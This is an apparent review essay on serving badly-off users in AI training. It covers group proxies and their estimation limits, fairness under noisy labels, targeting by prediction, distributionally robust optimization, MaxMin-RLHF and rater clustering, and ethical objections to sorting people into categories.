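In this case, counting people towards each group by probability, as LinkedIn does, gives the correct gap of 40 points. Each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 70% advantaged and 30% disadvantaged. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is accurate for large samples if people with the same proxy fare equally well whatever their group. But in the earlier example with 1,000 users, wellbeing depended only on group membership, so counting by probability would show just 31% of the true gap, compared with 45% for simple flags. Which method is better depends on whether outcomes follow the group or the neighbourhood, and a developer who has never seen people's groups usually can't tell.

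Kallus and colleagues prove that this is a general obstacle. The developer has one dataset with proxies and outcomes, and another with proxies and groups, but none with all three. Unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcome, several gaps will fit the same data, and collecting more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

A second example from Chen and colleagues shows how wide the range of possible gaps can be. The neighbourhoods are the same, but the lender approves 73 people in the rich one and 27 in the poor one. Only 30 people in the rich neighbourhood belong to the disadvantaged group, so between 43 and 70 of the 73 could come from the advantaged group. Of the 27, anywhere from none to all could. The lender might therefore have approved between 43% and 97% of the advantaged group, with the remaining approvals going to the disadvantaged group. The gap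 could be anywhere from 94 points in favour of the advantaged group to 14 points against it. The actual gap in the example is 10 points in favour, while assigning people by neighbourhood gives an estimate of 46 and counting by probability gives 18.

Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. The applicants had also reported their race, so the true gaps were known. The ranges contained them but were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. Better proxies can reveal a gap. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted both ethnicity and the right dose well enough to show that a dosing algorithm identified the need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others.

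Without such strong proxies, even the direction of the error is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues found that assigning people to groups generally exaggerated gaps in mortgage approvals. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that BISG shrank racial gaps in several outcomes and that the standard correction overshot. Raising accuracy doesn't always help. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that a proxy can distort an estimate of discrimination even when it classifies most individuals correctly. *Distributionally Robust Data Join* (Awasthi, Jung and Morgenstern, 2023) cites a result that the most accurate possible guess of people's groups can give the most biased estimate of unfairness.

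These results are a strong objection to using proxies for ethnicity, but a weaker one to predicting need. In the first lending example, neighbourhood is a misleading proxy for race but predicts refusals perfectly. A developer who wanted to help the people without loans could have used it to find all 100 of them. Correct labels for the disadvantaged group would have found only 70 of them, along with 30 people who already had loans. The example is extreme, but it suggests that a developer who cares about low wellbeing should predict wellbeing directly, and use ethnicity only if it improves that prediction.

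### Training with unreliable groups

A developer who does want to protect particular groups can plan for errors in the labels. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that must meet a fairness requirement in every group, such as recognising qualified people about as often in one group as in the population as a whole. The naive approach treats the labels as correct. If a classifier meets the requirement in the labelled groups, and the proxy puts the right number of people in a group, the violation in the true group can't exceed the share of its members who have the wrong label. The proxy in the example of 1,000 users fails this condition because it flags 170 people instead of 100. A more general bound, based on the overlap between the flagged people and the true members, then allows a violation of up to 53 percentage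 points, compared with 20 under the simpler bound.

Wang and colleagues propose two better methods. One requires fairness for every population that differs from the flagged one by no more than the estimated error. The other uses a small extra dataset with both true and noisy labels to estimate how often people with each noisy label belong to each true group. It then requires fairness under the worst assignment of people to groups that fits those rates, including assignments in which the errors are related to outcomes. This second method applies the reasoning behind Kallus and colleagues' ranges to training.

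Both methods reduce accuracy. In one experiment, the classifier predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000, and had to find high earners in each of three racial groups almost as often as it did overall. With the true groups, it misclassified 14.6% of people. When 10% of the group labels were wrong, the first method's error rate was 15.2% and the second's was 14.8%. At 30% wrong, the rates were 21.6% and 15.8%, and at 50% both were about 22%. Since about 24% of the people in this dataset earn more than $50,000, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be wrong only slightly more often. The naive approach's error rate stayed close to 14.6% throughout, but it increasingly violated the fairness requirement for the true groups as the labels got worse.

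Protection therefore removes little of what the classifier has learned when the labels are fairly good, especially if the developer can collect a small set of true labels, but it removes most of it when the labels are bad. The experiment may also make the naive approach look better than it would in practice, because the researchers changed labels at random, while the errors in real proxies are related to outcomes.

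The same caution would change what a worst-group objective does. A developer who knows only that 80 of the 170 flagged people belong to the group would have to allow for the possibility that those 80 have the highest losses of the 170, and that the 20 group members who weren't flagged have the highest losses among all unflagged people. As the proxy gets weaker, the objective comes closer to helping whoever has a high loss, regardless of group.

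### How much prediction is worth

The value of directly predicting need depends on how good the predictions are and what the developer does with them. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) analyses this for public agencies. In the paper's model, an agency wants to find everyone in the fraction β of the population with the lowest wellbeing, but it can screen only a fraction α of people, meaning examine them to see whether they need help. The agency predicts everyone's wellbeing and screens those with the lowest predictions. The value of the system, V, is the share of the worst-off that the agency screens.

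If wellbeing and the prediction errors both follow bell curves, and the errors are unrelated to the predictions, then

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

R² is the share of the variation in wellbeing that the predictions explain, so √R² is the correlation between predicted and actual wellbeing. Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction of the population into a cut-off on a standard bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that two correlated variables both fall below their cut-offs, which here is the share of the population who are both badly off and screened. Dividing this by β gives the share of the worst-off who are screened. The formula also works when the logarithm of wellbeing follows a bell curve, as the logarithm of income roughly does.

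Suppose the agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of the population, can screen a fifth of the population, and has a predictor that explains 25% of the variation. It would find about 44% of the worst-off fifth, compared with 20% if it screened people at random. It could find more by screening twice as many people or by raising the explained variation to 45%. The formula gives the following results per 1,000 people.

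| | Worst-off people found, out of 200 | Other people screened |
|---|---|---|
| Screen 200, explain 25% | 87 (44%) | 113 |
| Screen 400, explain 25% | 138 (69%) | 262 |
| Screen 200, explain 45% | 109 (54%) | 91 |

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare such options using the prediction-access ratio, the gain in V from screening more people divided by the gain from predicting better. Here, the extra screening finds 51 more people and the better predictor finds 22 more, so the ratio is about 2.3. The agency should expand screening unless it costs more than 2.3 times as much as the better predictor.

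For small, equal increases in α and R², the paper proves that the ratio is at least 1 across a wide range of conditions. For example, this holds when the predictor explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the target group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency screens no more people than the group contains. The ratio can become extremely large when the agency can screen very few people. Better prediction helps more than extra screening at two extremes. One is when an agency that has been choosing people at random gets a first, crude predictor. The other is when a nearly perfect predictor improves slightly and the agency can screen just enough people to cover the whole target group.

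The formula also gives a rough estimate of the errors in a means test. Suppose a score based on household traits explains half of the variation in the logarithm of household spending, and a programme pays the fifth of households with the lowest scores. The programme would miss about 43% of the poorest fifth, and the same share of the households it pays would not be in the poorest fifth. The errors may be larger if the data on traits are out of date, or if applicants learn how the score is calculated, as people did in Colombia. A household score also misses anyone who is badly off within a comfortable household.

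### German jobseekers

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested their analysis on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They used demographic details, work history and the most recent job to predict how long a person would stay unemployed, training the model on spells from 2010 and 2011 and testing it on spells from 2015. The target group was the roughly 15% of cases in which unemployment lasted more than a year.

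The model explained only 15% of the variation, which is typical for predictions of how people's lives will go. Screening a tenth of jobseekers found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening a quarter found 56%. The bell-curve formula would have predicted somewhat lower shares, about 23% and 47%. To find three quarters of the long-term unemployed, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers, and more than two thirds of them would not be in that group.

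When the office could screen few people, more screening again helped much more than better prediction with the trained model, but its relative advantage fell as screening became more common. The researchers compared screening an extra 10% of jobseekers with explaining an extra 10% of the variation, which they simulated by shrinking all the model's errors in the same proportion. They also tried a simple decision tree that asks at most four questions about each person. It found slightly fewer of the people at risk, but the office could make up the difference by screening more jobseekers. A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for a rule that caseworkers can explain.

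### Where the comparison with AI training breaks down

In this model, screening someone who doesn't need help uses up a place but does no harm. The formula counts only the worst-off people found, so screening everyone scores 100%, as universal provision would. This assumption suits an employment office that offers an interview.

An AI developer with the budget to survey some users about their lives, or to collect extra comparisons from people who are badly off, can also use a rough proxy to decide whom to approach. The survey then shows who is in need, so a wrong guess wastes only one survey. As in the advice to employment offices, once the proxy is moderately good, approaching more people will usually help more than refining it.

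The advice can reverse when the flag determines the training weights. Under a worst-group objective, giving more weight to one person leaves less for others. If the objective spreads all its weight evenly over the flagged people, the worst-off fifth gets 44% of it in the first row of the table above. Flagging 400 people instead of 200 reduces this share to about 34%, while the better predictor raises it to 54%. Flagging 400 people gives weight to 138 of the worst-off people instead of 87, but each of them gets half as much. Wrong flags also harm people directly if the model gives flagged people different answers, just as somebody else's demographic details made predictions of where people would go next less accurate.

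The German researchers also had a record of the outcome they wanted to predict, which was how long each person in the training data had been unemployed. A chatbot developer has conversations but no matching measure of wellbeing, and can't train or check a predictor without one. The developer would have to ask at least some users how they are doing and train the predictor on their answers. If the poorest users are the least willing to reply, the predictor will have the least data on them, and its errors will be largest for the people it was supposed to find.

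## The case for finding groups in the preference data

A developer can also search for groups in the choices and errors that training already records. Some raters may consistently pick the shorter of two answers, and a reward model may repeatedly mispredict some people's choices. A latent group is a set of people who share a pattern like this, whether or not the group has a name.

This approach has two advantages over asking and predicting. Users don't have to disclose their ethnicity, income or health, and they can't gain priority by giving a false answer. It can also protect groups that no one thought to list, such as people who work nights or write in a second language. A method that looks for large errors could also give more weight to people with combinations of traits that a list leaves out, such as the women over 60 in the sleep apnea study.

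### Protecting every group above a minimum size

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every user belongs to a group, but that the developer knows neither the groups nor how many there are. The developer sets only α, a minimum for the smallest group's share of users.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, in which everybody counts equally. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimizes the highest average loss that any permitted reweighting of the users could produce:

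max over Q, with D(Q, P) ≤ r, of the average loss under Q

P is the actual population, where each person has a weight of 1, and Q is a reweighted version of it. D is the chi-squared divergence, which here is the average squared difference between people's new weights and 1. The radius r limits how far the weights can move, and Hashimoto and colleagues set it to (1/α − 1)².

Suppose the smallest group contains a fifth of the users. If its members get a weight of 5 and everyone else gets 0, the average loss becomes that group's loss. This reweighting has a divergence of 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4, well within the radius of (5 − 1)² = 16. The robust loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of any group of that size, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on all their losses. If the smallest group's share, α, is a tenth, the radius rises to 81. These radii are larger than necessary. A radius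 of 16 covers groups as small as 6% of users, so DRO protects more groups than the developer asked for, but the bound is also further above the losses of the groups the developer meant to protect.

In practice, the developer picks a threshold and minimizes the average squared amount by which people's losses exceed it. People whose losses are below the threshold get no weight. With a threshold of 0.5, someone with a loss of 0.9 gets four times the weight of someone with a loss of 0.6. A smaller α calls for a higher threshold.

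Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate DRO with a model that must choose one number for all users. Nine tenths of the users want roughly −1 and the rest want roughly 1. Each user's loss is the distance between the chosen number and the one they want. Minimizing the average loss gives about −1, while DRO gives about 0. The minority's loss falls from 2 to 1, but the majority's rises from 0 to 1, and the average rises from 0.2 to 1. Anyone who rejects maximin because it ignores totals will object to this result too.

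The paper mainly concerns services that people can leave. If badly served users quit, the next model is trained on less data from them and serves them even worse. In a simulation, two groups started at equal size and with similarly high accuracy. Ordinary training came to favor one group by chance, and in most runs the other group was losing accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. DRO kept its accuracy at about 80%.

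Hashimoto and colleagues also collected feedback from 1,000 paid participants. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African American English and standard American English. Each participant used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how each system's user base would develop. For African American English, the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. The figures for standard American English fell slightly. Because the experimenters assigned the tweets, the result is about text in a dialect rather than the people who speak it.

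DRO gives weight to any high loss, even one caused by a mistake in the training data. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) address this in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* by training a second model, the adversary, to set the weights. The adversary receives each person's recorded features and the correct answer, so it can pick out people with high losses only if they have something recognisable in common.

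The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a high earner, above a random negative one. In census data on income, adversarial reweighting raised the AUC for the smallest group from 0.875 to 0.942, compared with 0.933 for the better of two versions of DRO. In data on reoffending, it lowered the AUC for the worst-served group from 0.674 to 0.658. A simple model could predict people's race from the other data with 90% accuracy in the census records but only 61% in the reoffending records. The method seems to work best where the data contain good proxies for group membership, though the developer doesn't need to know which features those are.

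### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chatbot training usually has comparisons instead of correct answers. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for groups in those comparisons and then apply a worst-group objective. Their method has two stages. The first finds the groups:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
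3. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The second stage trains the chatbot:

5. Score the chatbot's current answers with every reward model, and find the group with the lowest average score.
6. Adjust the chatbot to raise that group's score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Then go back to step 5.

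Suppose a rater has made three choices. The first reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second gives them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.34 and 0.09, so the rater joins the first group, even though the second model predicted the first choice better. Steps 2 to 4 are a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a model when some relevant facts are missing, in this case which group each rater belongs to.

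The developer needs to know which choices came from the same person, but nothing else about the raters. If each rater answers only once and 70% choose answer A, the data can't distinguish a population in which 70% always prefer A from one in which everybody picks A 70% of the time. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* points out that an earlier method for learning latent preferences also needs raters' identities during training, and proposes to learn the range of preferences from anonymous feedback instead.

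Everyone gets the same chatbot after training, so the developer never has to work out which group a user belongs to. The methods of Ramesh and colleagues and of Brodkey and colleagues do require this.

### What the MaxMin-RLHF experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model's error for a group has a lower limit proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the data. The limit also rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive. To test this, they had GPT-4 play raters from two groups, each told to prefer different things. They trained a single reward model on several mixtures of the two groups' choices and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

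| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than a coin toss. This can happen when two groups want opposite things, because a model that learns the majority's preferences will then make wrong predictions for the minority. Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1, so the model can serve even a fairly large minority poorly.

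The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on the scores. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the original model on 50 prompts. The minority in the table, which the paper calls P1B, preferred the MaxMin answers 60.0% of the time, compared with 45.1% for answers from a chatbot trained with a single reward model at 10:1. MaxMin also did slightly better for the other group, at 57.5% against 55.1%.

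This comparison favours MaxMin, because the paper describes an even mixture of the two groups in the data for its reward models. With a single reward model and an even mixture, the minority's win rate was 52.0%, so perhaps half of the 15-point gap came from the balance of the data. The comparison also used only fifty prompts. If the results for different prompts are independent, a 15-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors. But the pattern was the same for two other pairs of tastes, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

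In the first stage, EM had put all 60 raters in the training data in the right group by the fourth round. Real people would be harder to sort, because here there really were two groups, the researchers told the algorithm to look for two, and each simulated rater followed a written description of a taste.

### Small groups and shared tastes

MaxMin-RLHF learns each reward model from one group's choices alone, so it has little data to learn from when the group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeated a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which one group likes positive film reviews and the other likes short ones. The minority's share had to reach about 20% before MaxMin came close to treating the groups equally. Even when a worst-group objective prioritizes the right group, it can fail to help that group because the developer knows too little about what the group wants.

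*SharedRep-RLHF* gets round this by assuming that different groups' preferences depend on the same few traits of an answer. One layer of the reward model learns these traits from everybody's choices, and each group has its own weights on them. If everyone dislikes wrong answers, for example, the majority's choices teach the model to recognise wrong answers, which helps it predict the minority's choices too. The developer needs to know which group each rater belongs to, but the paper suggests that clustering could identify the groups.

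In a new film-review experiment, the majority liked short reviews, and the minority liked reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, it scored an average of 0.687 with shared traits and 0.590 with MaxMin. A chatbot trained on the true preferences scored 0.808. Shared traits also helped at every larger minority size the researchers tried, up to 20% of the data.

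The results were mixed on school mathematics problems, where everyone valued correct answers, but the majority also wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step Socratic questions. With a minority share of 5%, sharing raised the minority's score from 0.137 to 0.288. At 15% and 20%, plain MaxMin did better, by 0.317 to 0.277 and 0.296 to 0.270. Shared traits seem to be most useful when a group has too little data of its own, and they may obscure its preferences once it has enough. The experimenters also gave the groups in each task a preference in common, which real groups may lack.

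The paper's error bound for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows, no matter how little of the data comes from that group. This can't hold in general, because a developer couldn't learn the weights of a group that supplied no comparisons.

### Which group has the lowest reward

*SharedRep-RLHF* also has a lemma stating that the group with the lowest reward under MaxMin, the worst-group objective, is the one for which a chatbot trained for that group alone would have the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the chatbot's probabilities are spread across possible answers. Such a chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to p × exp(r/β), where p is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, r is the group's reward for it, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

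If the starting model treats all answers alike, the group with the highest entropy is the one whose rewards differ least between answers. Its members may not care much which answer they get, they may disagree with each other, or they may choose carelessly. None of these makes people badly off. The lemma also implies that which group is selected depends on the group's tastes and the starting model, not on how well the chatbot currently serves it.

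Suppose there are two possible answers and the starting model gives each half the time. A keen group has a reward of 1 for answer A and −1 for answer B, while an indifferent group has a reward of 0 for both. Always giving A would help the keen group without harming the indifferent group. But the lower of the two groups' average rewards can never rise above 0, because the indifferent group's average is always 0. Any change to the model also incurs a penalty, so the MaxMin objective is highest if the developer leaves the model as it is, and the keen group's average reward stays at 0. The loss of Ramesh and colleagues has a similar problem with evenly split groups.

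But the lemma isn't true in general, because its proof drops a term that differs between groups. Suppose the indifferent group's reward is 5 for both answers instead of 0. Its entropy is still the highest, but the keen group, whose reward is at most 1, now has the lowest reward. If the penalty is mild, MaxMin would then train the chatbot to give A nearly every time.

The raters' choices would be identical in both cases. The chance of picking one answer over another depends only on r(A) − r(B), so we can't tell from comparisons whether a group's rewards are both 0 or both 5. The group that Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm finds to have the lowest average score therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant in each reward model. The choice of where to put the scale's zero also decided whether Ana or Ben came first.

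A developer can set the zero point by convention, either by measuring each group's gain over the starting model or by comparing each group's result with the best result that group could have had, as Brodkey and colleagues do. These conventions can identify different groups as badly served, so the developer has to decide what counts as being badly served before using the data to find those groups.

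### Clustering since 2025

Several later methods also train one reward model per cluster of raters. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents this as a compromise between training one model for everybody and training one for each person, the latter being impractical. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses EM, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but all its clusters share the part of the model that interprets the robot's behaviour. Each cluster's reward model also learns a little from the other clusters' raters, which makes the models more stable for small clusters with few or unreliable labels.

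Finding the clusters can be difficult even in a simple simulation. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 liked concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. They described each rater by the average content and length of the answers the rater preferred, and chose three clusters because that number separated the raters best. The clusters matched the true groups only partly, scoring 0.443 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

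Even so, separate reward models raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The baseline was worse than a coin toss, so the improvement might look smaller against a stronger baseline. The test set was also small, with only a quarter of the 60 raters.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), by contrast, point out in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that some users give low scores because their tastes are harder to satisfy. People who want highly technical answers may score a chatbot lower than people who want short ones, however good it is. Their method therefore compares each answer's reward with the past average for the same cluster. If one cluster averages 0.3 and another 0.8, a reward of 0.4 counts as a success for the first, while 0.7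 counts as a failure for the second.

They tested this on a model that predicts which film a person will watch next. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%, but the gain disappeared when they assigned people to clusters at random. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters narrowed slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. A rival method that infers each person's latent preferences was almost as accurate overall, at 75.3%, but widened the gap to 23.2 points. Personalization that improves average accuracy can therefore leave some clusters further behind.

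*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) is the closest of these studies to the problem of finding badly served people. The researchers used 1,300 conversations in which real people sought emotional support and rated the help they received. They defined the minority as users who gave high ratings no more than 60% of the time, which covered 18.6% of conversations. These users gave high ratings to 44% of replies that offered comfort or reassurance, but only 33% of those that offered questions, information or suggestions. For the majority, the figures were 94% and 91%. These differences would give a developer some idea where to start in serving the minority better.

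Fu and colleagues trained two models to predict ratings and used EM to assign each user to the model that fitted their conversations better. For the minority, the F1 score for detecting low satisfaction rose from 0.29 to 0.80. But the score for detecting high satisfaction fell from 0.53 to 0.46, so the minority's model may partly have learned to predict low ratings more often. The researchers also started EM with 20 known users from each group, and reported the round that scored best on the evaluation data. Some small subgroups of the minority still got poor predictions. A low rating is also ambiguous, because it can come from a user who had a bad conversation or from one who rarely gives high ratings.

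### Choosing the number of groups

MaxMin-RLHF needs the number of groups as an input, and if that number is too low, a small group can be merged into a larger one. Suppose 60 raters have one taste, 35 have a second and 5 have a third, and the developer looks for two groups. The last five will probably be assigned to whichever cluster is closer to their taste. If they are grouped with the 35, they make up an eighth of that cluster, and its reward model will mostly reflect the other members' taste. The worst-group objective can then protect the cluster as a whole but not these five raters, just as pooled training neglects a minority.

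Looking for many groups creates the opposite problem, because each cluster then has few raters and its average score is uncertain. A cluster may have the lowest estimate by chance rather than because it is badly served. Suppose all clusters are equally well served, with a true score of 0, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The lowest estimate will then average about −0.06 with two clusters and about −0.19 with 20.

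Developers can compare how well different numbers of clusters separate the raters. Wang, Peters and colleagues got about 20 clusters from this test, roughly the number at which the gap between clusters was smallest. But a number that suits the data as a whole may still merge a small group with a larger one. DRO doesn't require choosing a number of clusters, since it protects every sufficiently large set of people at once, including badly served people scattered across well-served groups. It needs a minimum size, which is also an assumption, but one that is easier to explain to the public. A developer can say that the system protects any 5% of users, but can't easily justify dividing them into exactly seven groups by taste.

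### Careless raters and neglected groups

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says raters may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Any of these differences can produce a high loss or a separate cluster, but only some would give a developer a reason to change the chatbot.

Some raters may click at random to finish quickly. A reward model that strongly favors one answer in each pair will often give their choices a low probability, while a model that scores every answer nearly the same will give each choice a probability of about one half. If a rater makes 20 random choices, the second model will typically assign them a probability nearly 90 times higher than a model that is 80% confident every time. EM will therefore tend to put careless raters in their own cluster. If the developer then measures rewards as gains over the starting model,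 this cluster will always score about zero, so a worst-group objective may prioritize people who didn't read the answers.

Lahoti and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect DRO and their own method, adversarial reweighting. They set DRO's minimum group size to 20% and randomly changed a growing share of the training labels. The two methods performed almost equally well for women until the share of wrong labels passed 20%. DRO's results then dropped sharply, because the mislabeled examples alone were numerous enough to count as a group that DRO had to protect. Adversarial reweighting also got worse, but more slowly, because random mistakes have no pattern for the adversary to find.

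A developer can partly separate the two kinds of rater by asking some questions twice. Someone with an unusual but settled taste will usually give the same answer again, while someone who clicks at random will do so only half the time. But people who are tired, unwell or reading in a second language may also be inconsistent, so dropping inconsistent raters could exclude some of the people the objective is supposed to favour. It would be safer to ask these raters for more data.

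Deliberate manipulation is harder to detect, because people who coordinate their answers will look consistent. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary can easily create a group with high losses that looks like a minority. When groups are inferred from the data, nobody can lie about which group they belong to, but a few organised raters might still form a cluster and receive all the weight under maximin. A milder weighting would limit how much they could gain.

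### When taste and disadvantage come apart

The groups in most of these experiments differ in whether they like short or long answers, plain or technical ones, and positive or brief reviews. These differences affect how useful a chatbot is, but they may have little to do with how well off people are. A busy lawyer and someone reading on a cracked phone may both prefer short answers. The people who want technical answers may be the hardest to satisfy, yet they could well be prosperous professionals.

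Grouping raters by preference may not help poor people much, even if preferences are correlated with poverty. Suppose 20% of 1,000 raters are poor, and 30% of poor raters prefer short answers, compared with 20% of everyone else. The cluster that prefers short answers then contains 60 poor raters and 160 others. If a worst-group objective gives all its weight to this cluster, poor raters get 27% of the weight, up from 20% in pooled training. However, the other 140 poor raters, who are 70% of all poor raters, get no weight.

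A developer could find groups that match disadvantage more closely by choosing the questions carefully. Comparisons between answers about debt, housing or benefits might separate people by their circumstances, whereas comparisons between film reviews probably won't. But the groups would still reflect what people want from the chatbot, and a poor person and a rich person may want the same advice about debt.

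Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the minorities their method protects may differ from historically disadvantaged demographic groups, and they consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. Chatbot training differs because, if the aim is to serve nobody badly, it doesn't matter whether the people with high losses are poor. The case for latent groups is strong for that aim, but the case for using them to favour people who are badly off in life depends on evidence that the model also serves those people worst.

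Preference data alone can't show whether a cluster contains worse-off users. Lahoti and colleagues say that methods like theirs are hard to evaluate in real use, because without demographic data nobody can check which groups gained. The public can't easily check either, because people can't tell whether "cluster 2" includes them. A developer could survey a sample of raters about their income, health and hardship, and publish how the answers differ between clusters. The developer would have to collect this information but wouldn't have to use it in the training objective.

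## The case against sorting people into categories

Asking people about themselves, predicting their circumstances and clustering their choices all sort people into groups. Some critics object to the sorting itself, arguing that even accurate sorting can harm the people it is meant to help. Several alternatives are designed to serve badly-off people without first identifying them.

### How categories can do harm

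In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) examine the risks of collecting data on race, gender and sexuality to make AI systems fairer. They want developers to deal with these risks before collecting such data, but they don't oppose all collection.

One risk is that a system puts people in the wrong category or offers none that fits, as when a form lists only two genders. Even a true answer can mislead, because the race people give on a form may differ from the race others see. If a woman identifies as white but strangers treat her as Black, records of self-declared race won't show the discrimination she faces. A chatbot that only reads text can't see her, so the dialect she writes in may matter more than anything she would tick on a form.

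Categories can also fix what it means to belong to a group. The US census counted some people as "mulatto" in 1870, added "quadroon" in 1890, and dropped both in 1900. It brought "mulatto" back in 1910 and abandoned it in 1930 (Benthall and Haynes, 2018, *Racial categories in machine learning*). A label could easily stay on a chatbot account after the user stops identifying with it, so Andrus and Villeneuve recommend letting people update their answers. They also warn that broad categories hide disadvantaged subgroups, such as those within "Asian American and Pacific Islander".

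Collecting the data also widens surveillance, often of communities that officials and companies already watch closely. Facebook inferred the "ethnic affinity" of its US users from the pages and posts they engaged with, and the news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could use it to hide housing adverts from people. Such uses make people more guarded. Andrus and Villeneuve report that users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

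Finally, people who hand over their data may lose the power to define unfair treatment. Insurers charge some demographic groups more and call this "actuarial fairness", because each person pays for their own statistical risk. An AI company would similarly decide whose complaints count when it chooses how to measure bad service.

Andrus and Villeneuve suggest data cooperatives and trusts, in which members help decide what to collect and what counts as unfair. When Indigenous tribes ran their own data collection, they rejected outsiders' "blood quantum" rules about who belonged. Cooperatives and trusts restore people's power more than they limit surveillance, because data that some people share willingly can reveal things about similar people who never agreed.

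### Traits that are dangerous to record

Identifying members of some groups is dangerous. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out that some countries punish homosexuality, and that authorities in many of them already use social media and dating apps to find or entrap people. If a developer compiled a list of gay users to serve them better, it would be valuable to those authorities.

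Sexual orientation and gender identity are also often missing from data, and may be impossible to measure. In 2017, researchers at Stanford trained a model on 35,326 facial images to guess people's sexual orientation. Tomasev and colleagues say that flaws in the study discredit its reported accuracy, but they expect that records of online behaviour could allow accurate guesses. They therefore want methods that improve fairness without direct access to group membership. They accept proxies when the data contain enough context, though a good proxy for sexual orientation would be about as dangerous as a record of it. They also suggest treating similar individuals similarly, which avoids this danger but gives nobody priority.

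### Pity and respect

Philosophers have also objected that identifying the worse-off can be demeaning. Wolff (1998), in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, criticises theories of equality that compensate people only for disadvantages they aren't responsible for. In his main example, quoted by Firth (2013) in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, someone can't find work although jobs are plentiful. To get benefits, he has to convince officials, and admit to himself, that he lacks the talent for any available job. Wolff concluded in a 1999 lecture, *Some rules for a society of equals*, that such a society would have "less inquisitive welfare policies".

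Firth replies that people feel ashamed of lacking a talent only if they believe their worth depends on it. Nobody would believe this in an ideal egalitarian society, so revealing a lack of talent wouldn't be shameful there. Her reply may succeed for that society, but chatbot users live in one where many people are ashamed of needing help, as Celhay and colleagues' work on welfare suggests.

A developer who infers need from conversations spares people from having to declare it, but Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, argues that a policy can insult people even if they are never told why they are being helped. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends out compensation cheques with letters of explanation. The letter to "the stupid and untalented" regrets that other people don't value what little they have to offer. Anderson holds that the policy would be disrespectful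 even without the letters, because it would still give people money on the ground that they are inferior.

How far this objection applies to an AI objective depends on the reason for the priority. Anderson distinguishes pity, which compares another person's condition with one's own, from compassion, which responds to suffering without comparing. Prioritarian weighting is closer to compassion because it depends on how badly off a person is, whereas maximin depends on how she compares with others. An objective that favours the people a model serves worst is the easiest to defend, because it implies a fault in the product, not in the user.

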